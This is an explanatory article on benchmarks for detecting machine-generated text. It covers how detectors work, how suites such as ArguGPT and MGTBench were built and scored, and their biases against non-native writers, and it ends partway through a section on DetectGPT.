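# ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4: what benchmarks for detecting machine-generated text measure

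## How machine-generated text detection is tested and scored

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Teachers, editors and review sites have a use for such a test. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and companies have built many detectors, which are programs that label or score a text as human-written or machine-generated. To compare detectors, researchers assemble a suite, which consists of texts of known origin, tasks on those texts, a set of detectors and a way to score them.

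Three benchmarks published in 2023 reached conclusions that seem to clash. In *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected essays by English learners and by GPT models, and concluded that detection within one domain (a kind of text and its source) "seems to be an easy task" for a trained classifier. In *MGTBench*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran thirteen detectors on the same texts, and a classifier they had trained on those texts won nearly every comparison. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on one source and tested them on another, and judged the problem "far from solved", though they also wrote that "In-domain detection is easy". The conclusions depend on how each group set up its test and what its scores measure. Differences in detectors or generators (the language models that write the machine texts) can hardly explain the gap, since all three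 groups tested the commercial detector GPTZero and a classifier of much the same type, and all three used ChatGPT.

ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4 came after GLTR, TuringBench and HC3. GLTR (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool that colours each word of a text by how predictable a language model finds it. With its help, 35 students raised their accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%. TuringBench (2021) gathered about 200,000 texts by people and 19 generators, none more advanced than GPT-3. HC3 (Guo and colleagues, 2023) paired nearly 40,000 questions with answers from human experts and from ChatGPT.

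### Two families of detector

Likelihood-based detectors score how predictable a text is to a language model. The simplest one feeds the text to a model, notes the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and averages the logarithms:

score(x) = (1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. The score is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. The detector labels predictable texts as machine-generated because generators mostly pick the words they rank as most likely, while people more often choose lower-ranked words. Gehrmann and colleagues found that human texts used words outside GPT-2's 100 most likely predictions 2.41 times as often as machine texts did.

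He and colleagues scored texts with GPT-2 medium, a fairly small model from 2019. On their student essays, a cut at about −3.0 separated the human texts from those of six generators. A score of −3.0 means a typical probability of about 5% per token. Many papers instead use perplexity, the exponential of the negated score, so −3.0 becomes a perplexity of about 20 and predictable text has low perplexity. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, ran the same scoring model on HC3 and got a median perplexity of 33 for the human answers and 8 for ChatGPT's, on either side of the cut at 20. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) still includes the method as a baseline, with a newer scoring model, LLaMA-3-8B.

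Trained detectors learn to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples. The usual starting point is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters that converts text into a list of numbers and does not generate text. The researcher adds a small layer with two outputs, "human" and "machine", shows the model thousands of labelled texts and adjusts all the parameters to reduce its errors. When Baidya and colleagues did this with one pass over 36,968 HC3 answers, the resulting detector ranked the held-out HC3 answers almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues had trained a RoBERTa classifier on the same corpus three years earlier. Their classifier, the HC3 detector, is a ready-made competitor in many later tests, including MGTBench.

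MGTBench calls likelihood-based detectors "metric-based" and trained detectors "model-based". Fitting a likelihood-based detector involves little more than choosing a cut-off, which limits both how it can go wrong and how it can improve. A trained detector has millions of parameters and will use any feature that separates the human and machine training texts, including features unrelated to who wrote them.

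GPTZero, a commercial detector, has changed over time. In 2023, He and colleagues described it as relying on perplexity and "burstiness" (roughly, how much the predictability varies within a text), yet listed it with the trained detectors. The same year, Wang and colleagues described it as a system trained on a large corpus of human and machine writing. By 2026, *GPTZero*, a paper by the company's own researchers Adam, Cui and colleagues, described a trained neural network that classifies text as human, AI or mixed. The company keeps the network's architecture secret. Its product page now advertises version 5.0 and says that a final step adjusts the output to avoid falsely accusing human writers, even if that means missing some machine-generated text. GPTZero scores from 2023 therefore apply to a program that the company has since replaced.

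### What the builder of a suite chooses

Benchmark builders label each text by where they got it, rather than by reading it and judging who wrote it. Text from a forum or exam archive counts as human, and text generated by a model counts as machine. This makes labeling easy and the labels mostly reliable, but every difference between the two ways of collecting text also ends up in the data.

A benchmark starts with a source of human-written text, and the name of that source can mislead. Baidya and colleagues describe their version of HC3 as covering five domains, including finance and medicine, but 16,153 of its 23,363 question-and-answer pairs come from a single Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A detector's average score on that corpus therefore mostly reflects how it performs on Reddit text.

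For a second corpus, Baidya and colleagues had the open model Mistral-7B answer 15,000 questions from the same Reddit forum. People had already answered these questions, so topic doesn't reveal which answers are machine-generated. They set the model's temperature, which controls how often a generator departs from its likeliest words, to 0.7. A lower temperature makes text more predictable and so easier for a likelihood-based detector to catch. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that a generator forced to pick unlikely words could fool their tool, though its text would become less coherent. The wording of the prompt matters too. MGTBench used one template per dataset, while M4 used between two and eight prompts per generator, some asking for an answer suited to a five-year-old and others for a formal academic voice.

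Raw texts then need cleaning to remove surface artifacts, which are differences between the classes that come from collection or formatting. Adam and colleagues show, for example, a dataset of scientific papers in which the human text is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine text has normal capitals and spacing. A detector trained on such data can score very well by checking for capital letters. For this reason, Liu and colleagues gave both classes the same spacing, line breaks and capitals, and deleted sentences in which ChatGPT introduced itself as an AI model.

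The best-known shortcut a detector can learn is length, since chatbots tend to write longer answers than people do. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count, and argue that their simpler classifiers would otherwise have learned to measure length. For MGTBench, He and colleagues instead asked the generators for a certain number of words, and found that some followed the request much more closely than others.

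The split between training and test texts probably matters most. In an in-distribution test, both come from the same sources and generators. In an out-of-distribution test, the test texts involve a generator, domain, language or prompt that was absent from the detector's training. Scores can differ greatly between the two. Baidya and colleagues trained a random forest on 22 simple features, such as sentence length and comma density. It scored 0.977 (on the AUROC scale explained below, where 0.5 is chance) when trained and tested on HC3, but 0.634 when trained on the Mistral corpus and tested on HC3. They call this a cross-domain result, but the change of generator may explain as much of the drop as the change of domain, given how much of HC3 comes from the same Reddit forum.

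### From counts to scores

The last choice is which metric to report. Suppose a test has 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, and a detector flags 800 of the machine texts and 50 of the human ones.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all texts with the right label: (800 + 950) / 2,000 = 0.875.
- **Recall**, also called the true positive rate, is the share of machine texts that the detector flags: 800 / 1,000 = 0.800.
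- The **false positive rate** is the share of human texts wrongly flagged: 50 / 1,000 = 0.050.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are machine-generated: 800 / 850 = 0.941. It depends on the mix, and where machine text is rare the same detector's flags are wrong far more often.
- The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.865.
- **Macro-F1** averages that figure with the F1 score for the human class, which is 0.884 here, and comes to 0.874.

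The scores of detectors that pay no attention to the text are worth knowing by heart:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 800 machine and 50 human texts | 0.875 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| Labels every text "machine" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Labels every text "human" | 0.500 | counted as 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
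| Tosses a coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On a test set of 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human texts, a program that always answers "machine" catches every machine text, so its recall is 1. Half its flags are wrong, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. A program that always answers "human" flags nothing and gets an F1 score of 0. (Its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is usually counted as 0.) Neither program can distinguish machine text from human text, and both have an accuracy of 0.5. Their F1 scores differ because F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving human texts unflagged. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes, is 0.333 for both programs, since each gets 0.667 on one class and 0 on the other.

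On a balanced test, a detector that flags every text as machine-generated has an F1 score of about 0.67. A score of 0.60 is therefore worse than flagging everything, though readers used to thinking of 0.5 as chance can easily misread it. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports "Best-F1" scores between 66.67 and 66.82 out of 100 for a detector called IRM on five test sets. "Best-F1" most naturally means the F1 score at the most favourable cut-off. IRM's scores are almost exactly the minimum possible on a balanced test, 66.67, because some cut-off always flags every text.

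Most detectors give each text a score, which becomes a label only once someone chooses a cut-off. **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1, while guessing or giving every text the same score gets 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts above machine texts. For likelihood-based detectors, AUROC varies widely with the texts. Baidya and colleagues got between 0.89 and 0.93 with five scoring models on their two corpora, while *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an average of 0.484 over six generators for the plain log-likelihood version.

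AUROC ignores the cut-off, so it can be high even when the labels are nearly useless. Baidya and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of RoBERTa, on HC3 and tested it on the Mistral corpus. The AUROC was 0.876, but the accuracy was only 0.573. The average score was 0.9997 for machine texts and 0.853 for human texts, so the detector ranked the texts mostly correctly but scored nearly all of them above the cut-off of 0.5. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 85% of the human texts as machine-generated, which makes its F1 score about 0.70, barely better than labelling everything "machine".

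A teacher or editor needs to know how many machine texts a detector catches while falsely accusing very few people. **Recall at a fixed false positive rate** measures this. The tester sets the cut-off so that, say, 1% of human texts get flagged, and reports the share of machine texts caught at that cut-off. Adam and colleagues did this for Binoculars, an open-source detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on 1,000 human and 1,000 machine pieces of creative writing. Its AUROC was 0.824, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0.224, so it caught 224 of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about ten human ones. The testers work for a competitor of Binoculars, but bias isn't needed to explain the gap between the two scores, because AUROC averages over every possible cut-off and most of them would flag far too many people.

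Even this measure only allows comparison when every detector has the same false positive rate. In the same results, Adam and colleagues set the open-source detectors to a rate of 1% but ran the commercial ones at their built-in cut-offs. Originality, a commercial detector, had a recall of 0.951 on scientific abstracts. Its accuracy of 0.965 implies that it also flagged about 2% of the human abstracts, twice the rate set for Binoculars.

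## ArguGPT: essays by English learners and GPT models

ArguGPT is the narrowest of the three suites. Every text in it is a short argumentative essay answering an exam-style question, such as whether young people enjoy life more than older people do. Liu and colleagues built it for teachers of English as a foreign language who want to know whether they, or a program, can tell a student's homework from ChatGPT's. The machine essays in its main corpus come from seven OpenAI models. The oldest is gpt2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Because ArguGPT was first posted in April 2023, the newest is gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT.

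### Where the human essays come from

The 4,115 human essays come from three sources. University students in China wrote the WECCL (Written English Corpus of Chinese Learners) essays in class or as homework. People with eleven different first languages wrote the TOEFL11 essays for TOEFL, the English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. The third set is for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. No public corpus of GRE essays existed, so Liu and colleagues gathered 981 from 14 sets of exam-preparation materials and kept 590 after removing duplicates and malformed questions. These are sample essays for candidates to imitate.

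| Source | Essays | Mean length (words) | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WECCL, human | 1,845 | 244 | 25 | 369 | 1,107 | 369 |
| WECCL, machine | 1,813 | 244 | 25 | 281 | 785 | 747 |
| TOEFL11, human | 1,680 | 299 | 8 | 336 | 1,008 | 336 |
| TOEFL11, machine | 1,635 | 270 | 8 | 346 | 953 | 336 |
| GRE, human | 590 | 578 | 590 | 6 | 152 | 432 |
| GRE, machine | 590 | 455 | 590 | 2 | 145 | 443 |

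The last three columns count essays by score level. From WECCL and TOEFL11, Liu and colleagues chose to draw one low-scoring and one high-scoring human essay for every three in the middle. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), the full TOEFL11 corpus of 12,100 essays, from 2006 and 2007, has 11.0% in the low band, 54.3% in the middle and 34.7% in the high one. ArguGPT's TOEFL11 sample therefore has nearly twice the full corpus's share of low-scoring essays and little more than half its share of high-scoring ones.

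The human and machine essays are only roughly balanced, although Liu and colleagues call the corpus balanced. On WECCL questions, more than 40% of the machine essays reached the high level, compared with 20% of the human ones. Raters at ETS, the company that runs TOEFL, scored the human TOEFL essays, while YouDao, a Chinese automated essay scorer, scored everything else, so the levels don't all come from the same scoring method.

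Automated scorers may well score machine-written essays higher than people would. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write GRE essays, then scored them with both trained human raters and e-rater, the automated scorer that ETS uses for the exam. E-rater gave all ten models a higher average than the human raters did. GPT-3.5 averaged 5.00 out of 6 from e-rater and 4.42 from the human raters. If YouDao also scores machine essays higher than people would, a "medium" machine essay in ArguGPT is weaker than a "medium" essay by a TOEFL candidate.

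### Prompts, filters and cleaning

Liu and colleagues prompted the models with the exam question and an instruction. They wrote twenty candidate instructions, kept five after reading the results, and chose the one whose essays got the highest average score from YouDao. It asks whether the writer agrees, requests specific reasons and examples, and sets a length of roughly 300, 400 or 500 words depending on the exam. One rejected instruction told the model to write like a professional American author who might win the Nobel Prize in literature. The averages for the five instructions ranged from 19.9 to 20.7 points, so the wording made little difference to the score.

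The criterion Liu and colleagues used to choose an instruction probably matters more than which instruction won. They wanted the one that produced the best essays, and none of the five finalists told the model to write like a language learner or to make mistakes. A student trying to pass off machine text as homework has an obvious reason to ask for that.

ArguGPT generated 30 essays per model for each TOEFL question, six at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. For the GRE questions, it used only the two strongest models and generated one essay per question. GPT-2 doesn't follow instructions, so ArguGPT gave it opening sentences from human essays to continue and deleted those sentences afterwards.

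Much of the output was unusable, and three filters removed it:

- An essay had to have at least 100 words (50 for GPT-2).
- It couldn't repeat itself. Two sentences counted as similar if they shared 80% of their words, and an essay failed if 40% of its sentences were similar to one another.
- It couldn't overlap with another essay by the same model, which the same two thresholds decided.

The filters cut 9,647 generated essays to 4,708. Sampling to match the number of human essays, and removing by hand GPT-2 texts that weren't essays (one was a table of American election polling, another drifted into Chinese), left 4,038. Only 563 of GPT-2's 4,573 texts (12%) remained, compared with 97% of gpt-3.5-turbo's essays. ArguGPT's results for GPT-2 therefore apply to roughly the best eighth of its output.

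Liu and colleagues standardized spacing and capitalization in both the human and machine-written essays, and repaired apostrophes, so that "don-t" became "don't". They did not correct spelling or grammar, so the human essays still contain misspellings such as "oppsite", "transpotation" and "militarz".

### Near-perfect scores on essays, and a collapse on sentences

Liu and colleagues set aside 700 essays for testing, half human and half machine, and another 700 for tuning, and trained on the remaining 6,753. They split the data by essay, not by question, so a detector tested on a TOEFL essay was almost certainly trained on other answers to the same question. They trained two kinds of detector, the large version of RoBERTa and a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that takes a list of measurements for each text and finds the boundary that best separates human essays from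 machine ones.

Both were trained and tested at three levels of detail. In the table, "essay-trained" means the detector was trained on whole essays, and "matched" means it was trained on texts of the size it was tested on. The second column gives the accuracy of always answering with the more common class.

| Test texts | More common class | RoBERTa, essay-trained | RoBERTa, matched | SVM, essay-trained | SVM, matched |
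|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.00% | 99.38% | 99.38% | 95.14% | 95.14% |
| Paragraphs | 52.62% | 74.58% | 97.88% | 83.61% | 90.55% |
| Sentences | 54.18% | 49.73% | 93.84% | 72.15% | 81.00% |

The essay-trained RoBERTa made four or five mistakes on 700 essays, yet on single sentences it did worse than a program that gives the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training texts and test texts differing in length. That seems right, since the same model scored 93.84% after training on sentences, so single sentences do contain enough information to classify them. The simpler SVM's accuracy fell less. A detector's accuracy on whole essays doesn't show whether to trust it when it highlights individual sentences.

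The essay task was easy enough that the amount of training data hardly mattered. With a tenth of the training essays, RoBERTa still scored 97.67% in one of the paper's tables and 99.67% in another. Training on machine essays from a single generator was usually enough too. The exception was RoBERTa trained with machine essays only from gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 81.36% on the GPT-2 part of the test. When the machine essays came only from GPT-2, it scored 97.67% on the gpt-3.5-turbo part.

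Liu and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo itself as a detector. With no examples, it labeled nearly all the essays machine-written, and its accuracy was 50.33%. Giving it one or two examples didn't help.

### What gives the machine essays away

The SVM experiments are more informative than RoBERTa's near-perfect score because the researchers chose what each SVM could see.

| What the SVM could see | Number of features | Accuracy on essays |
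|---|---|---|
| Function words ("the", "of" and the like) | 467 | 95.14% |
| Sentence-structure rules | 939 | 91.71% |
| Parts of speech | 45 | 90.71% |
| All fairly frequent words | 2,409 | 90.71% |
| The 50 most common English words | 50 | 89.00% |
| Punctuation marks | 14 | 80.00% |
| The 10 most common English words | 10 | 75.14% |

In ArguGPT, a classifier using only the counts of 14 punctuation marks labeled four in five essays correctly. A classifier using the full vocabulary did no better than one using 45 parts of speech, which suggests that having learners and GPT models answer the same questions kept topic from revealing who wrote an essay. The two groups still differ in almost every aspect of style.

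Some of the differences are in how often certain phrases appear. Liu and colleagues counted three-word phrases in the 3,338 machine and 3,415 human essays of the training data. "I believe that" occurred 2,056 times in the machine essays, including 503 times in the 509 essays by text-davinci-001, and 207 times in the human ones. "Can lead to" occurred 1,152 times in the machine essays and 32 times in the human ones. These phrases reflect the habits of a few OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and an instruction that asked for an opinion with reasons. A detector that relied on them would have to learn a new list for each new generator.

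People used some phrases far more often than the models did, including "more and more" (753 times against 179), "what's more" (197 against 2), "in a word" (154 against 1) and "in the society" (147 against 1). A native speaker would rarely write the last of these. In the TOEFL essays, "more and more" was especially common among writers whose first language was Chinese or French. The list reflects how people learning English write, so it would be a poor guide to human writing in general.

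The two newest generators, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote more complex sentences than even the high-scoring learners on all six measures that Liu and colleagues report, most clearly in how often they joined phrases with "and". But the high-scoring learners matched or beat gpt-3.5-turbo on most measures of vocabulary.

### New generators and new writers

These results all concern essays much like the training essays. For an out-of-distribution test, Liu and colleagues wanted new questions answered by both people and models, but they could find no more human essays whose questions were public, so they used two separate sets of 500 essays instead.

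The machine set has 100 essays from each of five models. Four were new to the detectors: GPT-4, Anthropic's claude-instant, and two small open models, bloomz-7b and flan-t5-11b. The fifth was gpt-3.5-turbo again. Half of the prompts paired a new question with the old instruction, and half paired an old question with a new instruction. ChatGPT wrote the new questions and instructions. The human set has 100 essays from each of five stages of education in China, from high school to the last years of an English degree.

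| Essays by | RoBERTa | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 99.67% | 85.00% |
| GPT-4 | 100.00% | 88.00% |
| claude-instant | 97.00% | 75.00% |
| bloomz-7b | 95.67% | 60.00% |
| flan-t5-11b | 92.67% | 53.00% |
| **All five models** | **97.00%** | **72.20%** |
| **Chinese learners** | **98.47%** | **94.80%** |

The figures are the share of essays that each detector labelled correctly, and the two bold rows measure different things. Accuracy on a set of only machine texts is recall, because the only possible mistake is to miss one. Accuracy on a set of only human texts is 100% minus the false positive rate, because the only possible mistake is to label a human text as machine-generated.

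RoBERTa beat the SVM on both sets, with a recall of 97.00% against 72.20% and a false positive rate of about 1.5% against 5.2%. Detectors are harder to compare when one does well on one set and badly on the other. GPTZero and the HC3 detector flagged almost no learner essays but caught only 53.40% and 59.20% of the machine essays. Pooling the two sets wouldn't fully solve this, because their essays answer different questions and a detector could exploit the difference in topic.

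Liu and colleagues conclude that human essays are easier for detectors to classify than machine essays. I think this is because they changed the generator for the machine essays but kept the same kind of writer for the human essays. The new human essays come from Chinese learners, as the WECCL essays do, and Liu and colleagues expected the language to be similar. Five hundred essays by American undergraduates might have given a very different false positive rate.

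RoBERTa's 97.00% is still impressive. It kept its accuracy on GPT-4 and claude-instant, which are newer than its training data, while the SVM and the ready-made detectors became considerably less accurate. But these were still short, unedited argumentative essays, and half were written to the same instruction as the training essays. RoBERTa's recall on single sentences fell to 83.57% overall and to 63.85% for bloomz-7b.

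### Forty-three English teachers

Liu and colleagues also tested 43 instructors and teaching assistants from more than five Chinese universities, ranging from master's students to full professors, and paid them partly by the number of correct answers. Each participant rated ten TOEFL essays on a six-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely machine". People had written five of the essays (one low-scoring, three medium, one high), and five models had written one each. The participants then saw the correct answers, wrote down what they had noticed about the machine essays, and rated ten new essays in a second round.

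Over both rounds they were right 64.65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 77.44% of the human essays and 51.86% of the machine essays. Part of that gap comes from their tendency to answer "human", which these figures imply they did for about 63% of the essays.

| Author | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human, low score | 83.72% |
| Human, medium score | 77.52% |
| Human, high score | 70.93% |
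| gpt2-xl | 37.21% |
| text-babbage-001 | 46.51% |
| text-curie-001 | 46.51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.28% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 62.79% |

The instructors had the most trouble spotting essays by the oldest and weakest model. They mistook these essays for human writing nearly two times in three, which is worse than guessing, although each model's figure rests on only 86 ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructors expected a machine to write well and so attributed bad essays to students. The reasons the instructors gave fit this explanation. They judged an essay human when it had spelling mistakes, grammatical errors or personal experience in it, and one correctly identified a human essay because its mistakes looked like a German speaker's.

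Accuracy rose from 61.63% in the first round to 67.67% in the second, and on the machine essays from 47.91% to 55.81%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the teachers having seen the answers. That may be so, but no comparison group did two rounds without seeing them, and the overall gain of 26 correct answers in 430 falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (treating the answers as independent). *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) cites earlier work in which novice teachers generally could not tell human from machine texts, whatever the quality of the texts.

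### Fluency and authorship vary together

Language learners wrote all the WECCL and TOEFL essays, which make up 86% of the human essays in ArguGPT. The models wrote theirs from a prompt chosen to earn high marks. The machine essays therefore tend to be more fluent, and a detector could score well by treating fluent English as a sign of machine authorship. Such a detector would wrongly flag essays by people who write well.

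It is unclear whether the trained RoBERTa also treats polish as a sign of machine writing. The overused phrases suggest that it could have learned to. But it scored 99.15% on the part of the test containing GPT-2's essays, which the instructors mistook for students' work, so it must use something besides polish. The results on the new human essays are mixed. RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 5% of the sentences by high-school students and 11% of those by the most advanced English majors, as one would expect if fluency counted against a writer. But the English majors' essays were also more than twice as long as any other group's, and on whole essays the SVM showed the opposite pattern, flagging 8% of the high-school students' essays and 1% of the most advanced group's.

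Zhong and colleagues avoided one weakness of ArguGPT by using 200 essays that real GRE candidates wrote in 2021. The candidates still differed from the ten models in their mistakes. On e-rater's measure of mechanics, which covers errors such as those in capital letters and commas, the human essays scored −0.103 and the models between −0.050 and −0.010 (closer to zero is better). Seven e-rater features, with no access to the wording, separated human from machine essays with 94.8% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the model. These features include organisation and word length, so errors may not explain all of this accuracy. Still, errors are a large and easy clue even among people applying to graduate school, and Liu and colleagues' cleaning removes only those in capitals and spacing.

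A cleaner way to separate the effects of fluency and authorship is to change one and hold the other fixed. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a professional editor corrected them. The author and content stay the same, so a detector that responded only to who wrote the text should score both versions about the same. Many didn't, and their scores shifted in different directions. Editing lowered the share of manuscripts flagged by MAGE, a trained detector, by 10.7 percentage points and raised the share flagged by LastDE+, a likelihood-based detector, by 5.8 points. Heavier editing mostly brought larger shifts, though the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation. Park and colleagues consider the effect large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

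This shows that fluency alone can change a score. Park and colleagues didn't test ArguGPT's RoBERTa, so their result doesn't show which way its scores would change. My guess is that it would flag more manuscripts after editing, because the human essays it was trained on were mostly unedited learner English, but MAGE's result is a reason not to assume so.

In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), three likelihood-based detectors, which work from a language model's predictions, did worst on essays by beginners and improved steadily as the writers' English did, whereas the instructors found the weakest human writers the easiest to recognise. Beginners make mistakes that a teacher notices at once, but they also use a small range of common words, which are easy for a language model to predict. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports, for instance,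 that when ChatGPT simplified the word choices in American eighth-graders' essays, the average rate at which they were wrongly flagged as machine-generated rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

### What the GRE essays add

The 590 GRE essays are the only part of ArguGPT where the human writing is reliably good. Their vocabulary is richer than any model's on most measures. They are therefore the suite's best check on whether RoBERTa simply mistakes good English for machine writing, and RoBERTa passes. The test set contains 50 of them, and RoBERTa misclassified only four or five of all 700 test essays. Even if all those mistakes had been on human GRE essays, it would have labelled about nine in ten of the 50 correctly.

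The check has limits, however. RoBERTa had trained on the other GRE essays from the same preparation materials, 490 of them by people, so it may have learned what a sample answer looks like. It could also have used length to tell the essays apart, because the human GRE essays average 578 words and the machine ones 455. And a sample essay written for others to imitate, perhaps with an editor's help, is weak evidence of what ordinary candidates write in half an hour. The essays by Zhong and colleagues' candidates are much better evidence.

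Liu and colleagues could have run a harder test on the same data by training a detector on only the WECCL and TOEFL essays and counting how many of the GRE model answers it flagged. A low rate would have been evidence that a detector trained on learners' English doesn't mistake good writing for machine-generated text. None of their experiments leaves out a source in this way.

Later essay collections cover a wider range of human writing. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) introduced GEDE, which takes its 916 human essays from older collections that include work by American pupils in grades 6 to 12 and students at three British universities. These essays answer 826 tasks, compared with 623 in ArguGPT. All texts in GEDE are at most 320 words long, which makes length less useful for detection. GEDE also labels texts by eight levels of student and model contribution, instead of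 only as human or machine.

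## MGTBench: thirteen detectors on the same texts

MGTBench puts thirteen detectors into one program and runs them all on the same texts. ArguGPT, by contrast, mainly tests detectors that its builders trained, and keeps the kind of writing almost fixed. He and colleagues built MGTBench because each published detector came with its own texts, models and settings, so the published scores couldn't be used to tell which one was best.

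The program has three modules. An input module loads human and machine texts into a common format, a detection module runs the detectors, and an evaluation module compares their labels with the true ones. The main score is F1 for the machine class.

### Three versions, two sets of texts

"MGTBench" can refer to quite different experiments. He and colleagues posted three versions of the paper, and the third replaced all the texts.

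| Version | Human texts | Generators | Strongest detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Answers from three question-answering datasets (TruthfulQA, SQuAD, NarrativeQA) | ChatGPT | HC3 detector |
| June 2023 | The same | Six, two of them versions of ChatGPT | HC3 detector and a classifier trained on the suite |
| January 2024 | Student essays, stories, news | Six, including ChatGPT and Claude | The classifier trained on the suite |

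The texts in the first version were very short. Among the ChatGPT answers that the HC3 detector caught, the average length was 62 words for TruthfulQA, 20 for SQuAD and 30 for NarrativeQA. One full answer reads "Tesla died on 7 January 1943", which seems to contain nothing that could identify its author. The essays, stories and articles in the third version mostly run to several hundred words, which makes detection much easier. A paper that cites a mid-2023 finding from MGTBench is therefore citing results on different texts, with fewer detectors, than those in the third version. The results below come from the third version unless otherwise stated.

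### Essays, stories and news

Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *Ghostbuster*, had already collected the texts that the third version draws on, in order to train a detector of their own. The three datasets are:

- **Essay**, which holds high-school and university essays from the study website IvyPanda.
- **WP**, which holds stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts a premise and others write a story from it. Verma and colleagues took the last 100 posts of each of the 50 top posters as of October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.
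- **Reuters**, which holds news articles from a collection of 5,000 by 50 journalists.

MGTBench uses 1,000 entries from each. Its machine texts come from ChatGPT, Claude and four open models (ChatGLM, Dolly, GPT4All and StableLM).

A generator needs a prompt, and only the stories came with one. Verma and colleagues showed ChatGPT each human essay and asked it to write a fitting prompt, and for the news they asked it for a headline. The generator then wrote its own version from that prompt or headline, without seeing the human text. The topics therefore match, so a detector can't separate the two classes by topic alone. But the Reuters journalist had sources, figures and quotations, while the generator had only a headline and had to invent the details or leave them out. A trained detector could learn to spot missing detail, which comes from the set-up as much as from the generator.

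The instructions also set a target length, which was the length of the human text rounded to the nearest hundred words. In Verma and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's essays came close to the human ones, with a median of 559 words against 529. Claude wrote shorter texts, with a median of 384 words for news against 498 for the journalists. Length is therefore a useful clue for some generators but not much help for others. Six students who had used text generators before each labelled 50 of the documents as human or machine-written, and averaged 59% correct.

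MGTBench uses 80% of the texts for training and 20% for testing. The test is in-distribution and fairly small. With 1,000 texts in each class, it has about 200 human and 200 machine texts, and one misclassified text changes the F1 score by about 0.0025. A detector that flags none of the 200 human texts could still have an actual false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would matter to a university that checks thousands of essays.

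### Turning a text into one number

Eight of the thirteen detectors are likelihood-based, and all eight use GPT-2 medium to score texts. At each point in a text, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a probability, which also ranks the tokens from most to least likely. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, that ranked 1st, 2nd and 40th.

- **Log-Likelihood** is the average log probability described earlier, which comes to −2.30 here.
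- **Rank** averages the positions, (1 + 2 + 40) / 3 = 14.3. Machine text tends to have a lower average.
- **Log-Rank** averages the logarithms of the positions instead, which gives 1.46. The logarithm stops one very unusual word from dominating the result.
- **Entropy** measures how undecided GPT-2 was before each token, whichever token then came. It is zero where GPT-2 was certain and high where it spread its probability over many words.
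- **GLTR** uses the counts behind the coloured display of Gehrmann and colleagues' tool. It counts how many tokens were among the top 10 choices, how many came between there and the 100th, how many between there and the 1,000th, and how many lay beyond. The example gives 2, 1, 0 and 0.
- **LRR** divides the Log-Likelihood by the Log-Rank and drops the minus sign, which gives 1.58. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, proposed it after observing that the ratio is generally larger for machine text.
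- **DetectGPT** and **NPR** compare the text with slightly altered copies of itself.

MGTBench then fits a small classifier to each detector's scores on the training texts. For a detector with a single score, the classifier chooses a cut-off and which side of it counts as machine. The right side can depend on the kind of text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, tested the rule that higher entropy means machine text and got an average AUROC of 0.57 on news but 0.38 on stories. The 0.38 means that human stories tended to have higher entropy than machine ones, so a rule learned from news would have been backwards for stories.

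### DetectGPT step by step

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesized that almost any small rewording of a generator's text makes it less probable under that generator, because the generator chooses words to which it assigns high probability. People don't choose words according to the model's probabilities, so rewording their text may raise or lower its probability. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) divides the method based on this hypothesis into three steps: perturb, score and compare.

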